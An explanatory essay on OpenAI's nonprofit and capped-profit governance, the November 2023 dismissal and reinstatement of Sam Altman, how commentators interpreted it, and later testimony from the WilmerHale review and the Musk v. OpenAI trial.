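# Gillian Tett on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the governance of AI companies

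## OpenAI's structure and the five days of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to employ them, and by the following Wednesday the board had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats as part of the agreement. The board governed a charity, OpenAI, Inc., which controlled a business that investors were preparing to value at about $86 billion. The directors had no duty to earn those investors a return. Most commentary on the crisis is about how a charity came to hold that power and why its decision lasted only five days.

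### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, as co-chairs. The founders chose the nonprofit form so that the laboratory could concentrate on what helped humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as OpenAI (2015) wrote in its founding announcement. They also thought that if AI ever approached human ability, it would be important to have a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

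They were wrong about the cost, and OpenAI received only about $130 million of the pledge by its own count, as The Economist reported in *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. Because a charity has no shares to sell, OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors and employees would hold stakes much like those in any start-up, but their returns would be capped, for investors at a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Everything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit.

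OpenAI capped returns for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap therefore took effect only after an enormous success. OpenAI had that case in mind, and expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

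The cap on returns varied, though press accounts in 2023 often gave it as 100 times the investment for everyone. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds, and Altman put the figure in "single digits" in 2021. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the multiples with each investor. Microsoft, which made its first deal with OpenAI in July 2019, was not part of the initial round, as Fortune (2019) reported. The Economist described a rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. With compounding, the $1 billion in the example would become $1.2 billion after one year and more than $2 billion after four. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, however, a restructuring in October 2025 gave all holders ordinary stock instead.

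### Who answered to whom

The nonprofit board controlled the capped-profit company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. The charter is a short statement of principles in which OpenAI makes it its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A director's fiduciary duty is the legal duty to act in the interests of the organisation, which for a charity means serving its stated purpose. The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

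OpenAI did not hide any of this from investors. Under the capped-profit company's operating agreement, which Stratechery quoted in *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain*, the company had no obligation to make a profit. OpenAI advised investors on its website to think of their money as a donation, as heise online noted in *Investments are donations*.

Outsiders could not vote the directors out either. Bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove directors, so the board chose its own successors. It had eight members in March 2019. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, several later left, often citing conflicts of interest. By November 2023 the board had six members.

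| Director | Position in November 2023 | 17 November | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost his post and his seat | Chief executive, no seat |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman of the board; president of OpenAI | Lost his seat, then resigned | Back in management, no seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted to dismiss Altman | No seat |
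| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted to dismiss Altman | Kept his seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman | No seat |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Voted to dismiss Altman | No seat |

The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required a majority of four. With Altman and Brockman on the other side, all four remaining directors had to agree.

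OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests out of such decisions. In 2019 it allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes in the capped-profit company, but barred them from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Mathews (2023) reported a stricter rule in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, that no director could hold a stake. On 17 November the board wrote only that its independent directors held none, which fits the 2019 version better.

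Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although Bloomberg's reporters Tan, Ludlow and Miller (2023), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares*, described it as a 49% owner. In most companies a holding of that size would bring several seats. Microsoft had pledged its first $1 billion around 2019, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, and by 2023 its commitment had grown to about $13 billion. Stratechery pointed out that Microsoft had yet to hand over much of that sum, whether in cash or in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. The Irish Times, in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, was careful to call it a pledge of up to $13 billion, while many other reports treated it as money already invested.

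Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global were in an even weaker position. They had bought their shares from existing holders through tender offers, which gave them no say in governance. In the investment papers she reviewed, Mathews found nothing resembling a "key man" clause, which protects investors if a named executive leaves.

### From Friday to Wednesday

OpenAI (2023) announced on 17 November that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, but expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Although Brockman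 chaired the board, he had not known in advance about the meeting to dismiss Altman.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had almost no warning of Sam Altman's firing. Confino (2023), citing the news site Axios, reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Nadella found out one minute before the public announcement. The Economist reported that he found out a few minutes before Altman did. The accounts differ, but in either case OpenAI's largest investor had no real chance to object.

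Over the weekend the company told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, as MacLellan (2023) reported in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. Staff and investors therefore had a serious accusation but no facts to judge it by. Fortune (2023), citing Bloomberg, reported a different account from anonymous sources, who said Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. That account seems to conflict with the company's assurance that safety was not the issue. The directors did not explain themselves at length until later.

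Altman went back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive two days before, was pressing to rehire him and Brockman. The board refused and replaced her with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella responded shortly before midnight in California with *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), in which he wrote that he looked forward to working with Shear and that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", were joining Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

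On Monday the employees published a letter to the board demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if they did not. More than 500 had signed by the time of the first reports. The Irish Times put the number at 747 out of 770 by the end of the day. Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, also signed. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to the version InformationWeek printed in *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*.

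They also accused the board of telling the company's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. This is the account of people who wanted the directors gone. Yet the idea is less strange than it sounded to many readers at the time, because the company's survival is not its purpose under OpenAI's charter. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

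The three directors who had not changed sides held out through Monday. Meanwhile, customers approached the rival AI companies Anthropic and Cohere, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who joined Salesforce. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November, and Murati returned to her old job.

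### The share sale

A month before the crisis, Tan and colleagues had reported that OpenAI was negotiating a tender offer for its employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The company would issue no new equity, so the money would go to the staff who sold. The valuation was about three times the roughly $28 billion at which OpenAI had raised money in April, according to the human-resources news site HRKatha. Employees of private companies have few chances to sell their shares because there is no public market for them.

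The dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they no longer expected it to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. By Saturday night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. After Altman returned, the sale was set to go ahead, as Nover reported in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*, and employees got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to take part.

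Many of the people who signed the letter therefore stood to gain a good deal of money if it succeeded. The reporting does not show how many signed for that reason. Those with shares in OpenAI also risked a heavy loss, because the shares would probably have lost most of their value if 700 people had left for Microsoft.

### What the board could do, and what it could enforce

Formally, the directors were in a strong position. They could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino. Stratechery thought the structure a mistake but granted that a board with a duty to the mission was "in fact doing its job" if it believed that Altman was not serving that mission. OpenAI's investors had no vote, so they could not remove the directors as shareholders in an ordinary company could have. Some investors were exploring legal action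 on the Monday but did not specify what form it would take.

The board did not control what OpenAI needed to operate. OpenAI trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centres and depended on Microsoft for funding, some of which it had not yet received. Microsoft also held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, including its source code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue their work there, and the board would have hardly anyone left to pursue OpenAI's mission. Nadella's offer of jobs made this a real possibility, because employees could now quit on Monday and expect to be working again within days.

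Stratechery's conclusion that the directors "ultimately had no leverage" is somewhat overstated. Under the bylaws only the directors could change the board, so even a settlement that removed most of them needed their agreement. In return, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened, and Microsoft, which had committed some $13 billion, received a non-voting observer seat, as Altman and Taylor told the staff on 29 November.

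## What Gillian Tett said, and how other commentators read the crisis

Gillian Tett writes a weekly Financial Times column on economic, financial, political and social questions. She sits on the newspaper's editorial board, which she used to chair, and is Provost of King's College, Cambridge, according to Guildhall's *Gillian Tett*. A search found no column by her on Altman's dismissal or its aftermath, so the views of the crisis described below are other commentators'. The search did not cover broadcast interviews.

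Tett came to finance from social anthropology. She has a PhD in the subject from Cambridge, according to Google Play's *Gillian Tett*, and her books treat bankers as a community with its own customs. *Fool's Gold* (2009) is her history of the J.P. Morgan team that helped create the market in credit derivatives, contracts that pass the risk of a borrower's default from one party to another. *The Silo Effect* (2015) analyses the financial system "through the lens of cultural anthropology", according to Open to Debate's *Gillian Tett*. Tett uses "silo" to mean a department, profession or social group so closed off that its members do not know what other groups are doing. Before 2008, for example, separate desks at the same bank could hold parts of the same risk without anyone calculating the total.

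Her other well-known idea is "social silence", which she took from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and discussed in *Anthro-Vision* (2021). It refers to subjects that people don't discuss because they seem dull, technical or too obvious to mention, so nobody has to hide them. Her main example is credit derivatives. Before the crash, journalists and politicians followed the stock market closely but left derivatives to specialists, so a very large market grew with little public debate. A reader could apply both ideas to OpenAI's board, but that would not show what Tett thought of it.

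More recently, Tett (2026) asked why so many people in America and elsewhere view AI so negatively. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published her column in Arabic in July 2026 under the headline *هل ينجح الذكاء الاصطناعي في إزالة «الوحل الإداري»؟* ("Can AI clear away 'administrative sludge'?"). "Administrative sludge" means needless paperwork and procedure.

### Keeping the nonprofit board

On 10 November, a week before Altman's dismissal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented OpenAI's structure as a selling point. At a conference in Paris, he asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". The Economist took this as a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta. *Non-profit motives*, which the magazine published after Altman's return, said the week had made nonprofit set-ups look "rather less attractive".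 Microsoft seems to have agreed, because it was soon calling for OpenAI's governance to change.

John Thornhill, the founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, argued against scrapping the arrangement in a Financial Times column written just after the settlement. He did not defend how the directors had acted, and he conceded that the new three-man board looked better suited to ordinary fiduciary work. But he thought it would be "a tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold the heads of leading AI companies accountable for what their technology does. These executives, including Altman, accept that AI could be catastrophic. American business history has plenty of overly powerful chief executives with compliant boards, and even a well-meaning chief executive might cut corners to be first to human-level AI.

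This is a good argument for giving someone the power to overrule a chief executive, but a weaker one for giving that power to the board of a charity. Thornhill quoted an unnamed entrepreneur close to OpenAI, who called the directors "incredibly principled and brave" for confronting Altman but agreed that they deserved the attacks on their competence. The entrepreneur doubted that a board of "normal tech people" would take safety seriously. That is one person's opinion, and it concerns the character of directors more than the legal form of the organisation, since charities and ordinary companies can both appoint either kind of director.

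Thornhill also wrote that OpenAI's "kill switch" appeared to have fused, referring to the board's reported willingness to see the company destroyed for the sake of the mission. Several reports attributed that position to Helen Toner. Thornhill did not explain how to build a kill switch that would work.

An unsigned Financial Times article from the Monday of the crisis, reposted by Today in the Markets as *OpenAI’s turbulent weekend*, put more weight on outside control, arguing that AI developers who could not govern themselves "should expect to be governed". Tett sits on the newspaper's editorial board, but that doesn't show she wrote the article. The writer accepted that the directors might have had good reasons for their decision, and mentioned Altman's support for a new AI chip business, which raised "glaring concerns" about conflicts of interest. But the directors had themselves been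 less than candid in explaining the decision to staff, investors and Microsoft. The writer hoped that the AI safety institutes promised by the British and American governments would soon examine the leading companies' models, and thought the crisis strengthened the case for reserving AGI research for an international, non-commercial institute like Cern, the European particle physics laboratory.

People who worried about catastrophic risks from AI disagreed about this too. Financial Times reporters interviewed several of them for a feature that Today in the Markets reposted as *OpenAI and the rift at the heart of Silicon Valley*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, still wanted AI companies to devise "thoughtful governance structures", but said OpenAI had shown them to be "less robust than one would hope". He thought the world needed stronger regulation. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, was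 glad that at least one company had been accountable to something besides profit. He said, "I don't see any alternatives," and did not see governments doing anything.

Ord served with Toner and McCauley, who were on the losing side, on the advisory board of the Center for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He was also a little too harsh on governments. Twenty-eight countries had attended a British summit on AI safety that month, and Britain and the United States were setting up their safety institutes. But none of this gave a government the power to do what OpenAI's directors had just tried to do.

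The Economist's *OpenAI v CloseAI* focused more on what the new board would be like. It predicted that the board would make OpenAI more business-minded. Taylor and Summers had plenty of boardroom experience and might be more receptive than Toner and McCauley to Altman's "empire-building ambitions", although their views on AI safety were not known. One employee expected the staff, having "trauma-bonded" during the crisis, to become still more loyal to Altman. These forecasts were plausible, but they were based on reputations and one employee's impression. The article also repeated an expectation that Microsoft would get a seat on the board, but Microsoft got only an observer's place.

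### Defending the dismissal

Ann Skeet, a specialist in leadership ethics at Santa Clara University in California, went further than Thornhill in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023). She defended the board's decision on the grounds that a nonprofit's directors owe a duty to its mission, but admitted that the reason for the dismissal was still unknown.

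That admission leaves Skeet's case incomplete. OpenAI's charter supports her claim that the directors were entitled to act. But to say that they chose correctly, she also needed to know what Altman had done and whether dismissing him was likely to help the mission.

In the version published by Santa Clara University, Skeet recalled that Altman had gone on the podcast Hard Fork a few days before his dismissal and called AGI a "ridiculous and meaningless term", offering "really smart AI" as a definition. She suggested that the directors may have dismissed him because they took the term more seriously than he did, or because they thought OpenAI was about to reach AGI in a way that would not benefit humanity. The definition did matter, since Microsoft's licence depended on it. But a podcast remark is weak evidence of why four people voted as they did.

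Her more useful comment was that OpenAI's mission statement read more like a vision statement. A vision statement describes a future to aspire to, whereas a company's mission statement usually sets out its purpose. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" gives a director little to measure a chief executive's conduct against. Two directors could sincerely support the mission and still disagree completely over whether a product launch served it. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive on such grounds has to persuade people that it is right, and OpenAI's directors made little effort to do so.

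Other specialists doubted that the arrangement could have worked, whoever the directors were, though Fortune (2023) found governance experts divided. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business administration at Georgetown University, defended the nonprofit structure as "sensible given the original and ongoing strategy of the organization".

Some critics blamed the crisis on the directors' beliefs. Toner and McCauley had connections to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them are also long-termists, who believe that decisions today must take account of people in the far future and therefore worry about human extinction. The Financial Times reporters found that the crisis had strengthened a backlash against long-termism and given opponents of AI regulation a new argument. But the directors' beliefs are a weak explanation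 for the vote, because the reporters described connections to effective altruism for only two of the four directors who dismissed Altman.

### Capital against the board

Katharina Pistor is a professor of comparative law at Columbia Law School and the author of *The Code of Capital*, a book on how law creates wealth and inequality. She thought the week was neither novel nor surprising, and argued in *In AI, capital wins again* (2023) that capital usually wins when people have competing visions for an innovative product or business. If she is right, better directors would not have changed the result.

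She drew a comparison with finance, arguing that central banks will have no choice but to bail out the financial system again in the next crisis, because of its sheer size. If states cannot protect their citizens from capital, she argued, a small nonprofit with a few well-meaning directors "never stood a chance".

The comparison fits OpenAI only loosely. A central bank has the money for a rescue and gives in because it fears what refusing would do to the economy. OpenAI's directors had no such resources, and Microsoft and the staff, rather than investors in general, could force them to give in. Ord's description is closer to the events. He said the board had the power "on paper", but much of it turned out to lie with "Altman personally, and the employees and Microsoft".

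Pistor could reply that Microsoft is capital, and that employees with shares to sell are on the side of capital too. Thornhill thought the share sale had "no doubt amplified" the staff's applause for Altman. But this reply makes the theory very hard to test, because if investors, employees and a popular founder all count as capital, almost any defeat for the board would count as a victory for capital.

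The explanations lead to different advice. Pistor wrote that the nonprofit had "failed spectacularly to keep its for-profit offspring on a leash", and if that failure was inevitable, there is little point in designing better nonprofit controls. If the main problem was dependence on a single company, a charity with several suppliers and some money of its own might do better. The events of November 2023 don't show which explanation is right, because they involved only one charity, which depended almost wholly on one investor.

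### Comment without the directors' reasons

These writers were all trying to explain a decision for which the board had given one sentence of reasons. The most popular explanation was a fight between safety and commerce. The unsigned Financial Times article described two "tribes", a word Altman had used. The safety tribe, led by Sutskever, wanted to release AI carefully, while the commercial tribe wanted to speed up after the success of ChatGPT.

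There was some evidence for this. Toner had recently co-written a paper that implicitly criticised the release of ChatGPT without "detailed safety testing". She and her co-authors wrote that excitement over the chatbot had led Google and other companies to "accelerate or circumvent" their own safety and ethics reviews. Altman had also hinted in November at another major research advance, which could have sharpened the disagreement.

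There was also evidence against this reading. On the Monday that the article described the safety tribe as the apparent winner, the tribe's supposed leader signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already told staff that safety was not the reason for Altman's removal. Emmett Shear wrote on becoming interim chief executive that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. In Platformer's view, such statements all but exonerated Altman.

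That goes too far, because neither Lightcap nor Shear had voted on the dismissal, and Shear did not say what the real reason was. His wording is also consistent with a less direct connection with safety. Directors who no longer believed their chief executive would have had trouble overseeing safety, even if they had not quarrelled with him over a particular product.

Early comment is most reliable on the balance of power, because anyone could observe it, but even this was easy to misjudge from one day to the next. On the Monday, the unsigned article quoted Ben Thompson of Stratechery as suggesting that Microsoft had in effect "just acquired OpenAI for $0", but by late Tuesday Altman was on his way back to OpenAI.

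The commentary is hardly evidence on whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Skeet lacked the facts she needed to call the decision right, and most of the employees who called the directors incapable also lacked them. Altman's reinstatement does not settle the matter either. Thornhill wrote, with some irony, that the board had "concluded that Altman was in fact trustworthy enough" to return, but directors about to lose nearly their whole staff may agree to that without changing their minds.

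It was also too early to say how much of the defeat was due to the structure and how much to the way the directors used it. If the directors had made a detailed public case, they might have kept some employees on their side, or they might have lost anyway. Toner did not give a detailed public account of the directors' reasons until the following year.

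## What testimony and inquiries later showed

Helen Toner gave her first long account of Altman's dismissal in May 2024, six months after she left OpenAI's board. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that he had made the directors' job very difficult for years by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said he had an innocent explanation for each incident, but all four directors who dismissed him eventually decided they could not believe what he told them. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that she denied a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

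On the podcast, Toner was defending a decision that had led to her losing her board seat, and nobody cross-examined her. Her examples are more useful than her general verdict because other people could check or dispute them.

### Toner's examples

The best-known example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter. Taylor and Summers, from the new board, replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair reason for not asking the board's permission, but it does less to justify releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors.

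Toner later testified that she had not been surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for The Verge. Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". Musk's team called Zilis as a witness and his lawyers represented her, but on this point her account fits Toner's.

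Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. This mattered because OpenAI limited how many directors could hold a financial stake, and Altman presented himself as a director without one. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held it temporarily because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity (Lopatto, 2026). By April 2024 he no longer owned it. His explanation may well be true, but it doesn't explain why he had left the directors to find out about the fund from someone else.

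Her third complaint was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes how Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. These are the most serious examples, because outside directors depend on the chief executive for such facts. However, Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom may have been the former directors.

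Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she published her October 2023 paper, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever, who voted with Toner a few weeks later, testified that he too had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and that he had at one point supported removing her. His testimony makes Altman's annoyance easier to understand, but it isn't evidence either way about whether Altman lied to her colleagues.

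### Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Shortly before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* in The Economist. They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, whose nonprofit board existed to uphold the mission, but that self-governance had not worked there. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start regulating now.

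Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that an outside review had heard from both women and had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had already examined.

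Taylor and Summers had a stake in this too, since they had endorsed Altman's return and now shared responsibility for the company he ran. Their six months with him are weak evidence of how he behaved in earlier years, because a chief executive who has just lost his job for a lack of candour has good reason to be open with the next board.

Toner and McCauley's argument also has a gap, because most of Toner's examples are about a chief executive who kept things from his board, which could happen in a charity with no investors. Profit incentives better explain why the dismissal failed than why the directors wanted it. Regulation would not automatically solve the problem either, because a regulator that relied on what executives chose to tell it would be in much the same position as the old board.

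### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers had commissioned the review themselves, as the two members of a special committee of the new board. They interviewed several law firms and in December 2023 chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to an update to Altman and Taylor's announcement. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including executives and the old board's members and advisers.

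In March 2024 OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing WilmerHale's report on Altman's dismissal. It kept the full report private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. According to the summary, the law firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down. It ruled out worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told customers, investors and business partners.

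WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It found that they had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. It concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat.

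The published findings are less favourable to Altman than that outcome suggests. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had given its reasons accurately, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he was not candid with them. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The phrase "did not mandate removal" also settles little, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for many reasons that do not oblige it to. The finding on safety is about the directors' motives, so it leaves open whether Altman had misinformed them about safety reviews, as Toner alleged.

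The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the investigation "probably was not real". He pointed to a Washington Post report in which a person WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. This is one anonymous witness, but the worry is reasonable, because employees who criticised Altman would have been giving evidence against their boss. Zilis testified that her biggest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. OpenAI is more to blame for that than its lawyers, since it decided what to publish.

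### The evidence under oath

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning the charity's mission, and Microsoft for helping them. The judge threw out his claims in May 2026 after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Altman's 2023 firing came up repeatedly during the three-week trial. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's lawyers that the board had bungled the process, so witnesses faced hostile questions about both.

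Sutskever gave the most detailed evidence, in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

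Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then asked Sutskever where the memo's contents came from. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her stories with the other people involved. For example, he had written that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. It "didn't occur to me", he said of several such omissions. He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of Altman, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

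Murati's own testimony makes up for some of this, because she is a first-hand witness to what Altman said about one of the memo's accusations. That accusation was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip that board, apparently the same episode. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever, however, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

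She also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. Yet in November 2023 she had wanted him back, and she told the court that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Because her evidence hurt both sides, it is hard to dismiss as partisan. But in March 2024, while she still worked for Altman, she strongly denied a New York Times report that she had been a major source for the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted. Sutskever's deposition suggests that the newspaper was right, which counts against her credibility.

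McCauley testified by video that the directors had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior leaders. They were also hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Like Toner, she had an interest in justifying her vote, and her account of the culture was second-hand.

Sutskever's interests were more complicated. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth $7 billion, and he had said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had also founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. His evidence against Altman is more believable because he stood to lose money if it damaged OpenAI, but his criticism of the board suited OpenAI's legal case.

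Satya Nadella testified mostly about the board's failure to explain Sam Altman's firing. He said that whenever he asked specifically why Altman was fired, the directors "never gave me a specific answer", and he called the affair "amateur city", the Financial Times reported in *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI was ‘amateur city’*. He agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive. He also thought there might have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News, but offered no details.

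Nadella was not a neutral judge of whether the board should have fired Altman, because Microsoft was a defendant and owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth just over $200 billion. His complaint that he never got a reason is easier to believe, because OpenAI's own executives had the same experience. In Hagey's account, Murati and other executives told the board that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

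Altman denied the accusation. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, blaming "misunderstandings", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo reminded him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was unaware of their testimony but disagreed with it, according to The Mendocino Voice. He had more to lose than any other witness. His answer was also about his intentions, and the directors could have received wrong information even if he never meant to deceive them.

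### What the New Yorker documented

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, the New Yorker published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They discussed it with Lawfare in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people, read previously undisclosed internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to a close colleague of Altman's, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The memos came from Sutskever and Dario Amodei, among others. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

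Sutskever's memos appeared both in the magazine and in court, but they should count as evidence only once. Amodei's add more, because they show that the complaints did not all start with Murati. But Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, its main rival, and his claims are allegations. The documents are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman and wrote down why, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as described.

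### Safety, trust and execution

The idea that the board dismissed Altman in a dispute over safety now looks weaker than it did in 2023, but some evidence still supports it. Such a dispute would explain why Toner and McCauley cared so much about inaccurate reports on safety reviews. It also fits the directors' brief discussion, on the weekend after the dismissal, of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the most supportive. He also confirmed that Toner had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and recalled her putting it more bluntly.

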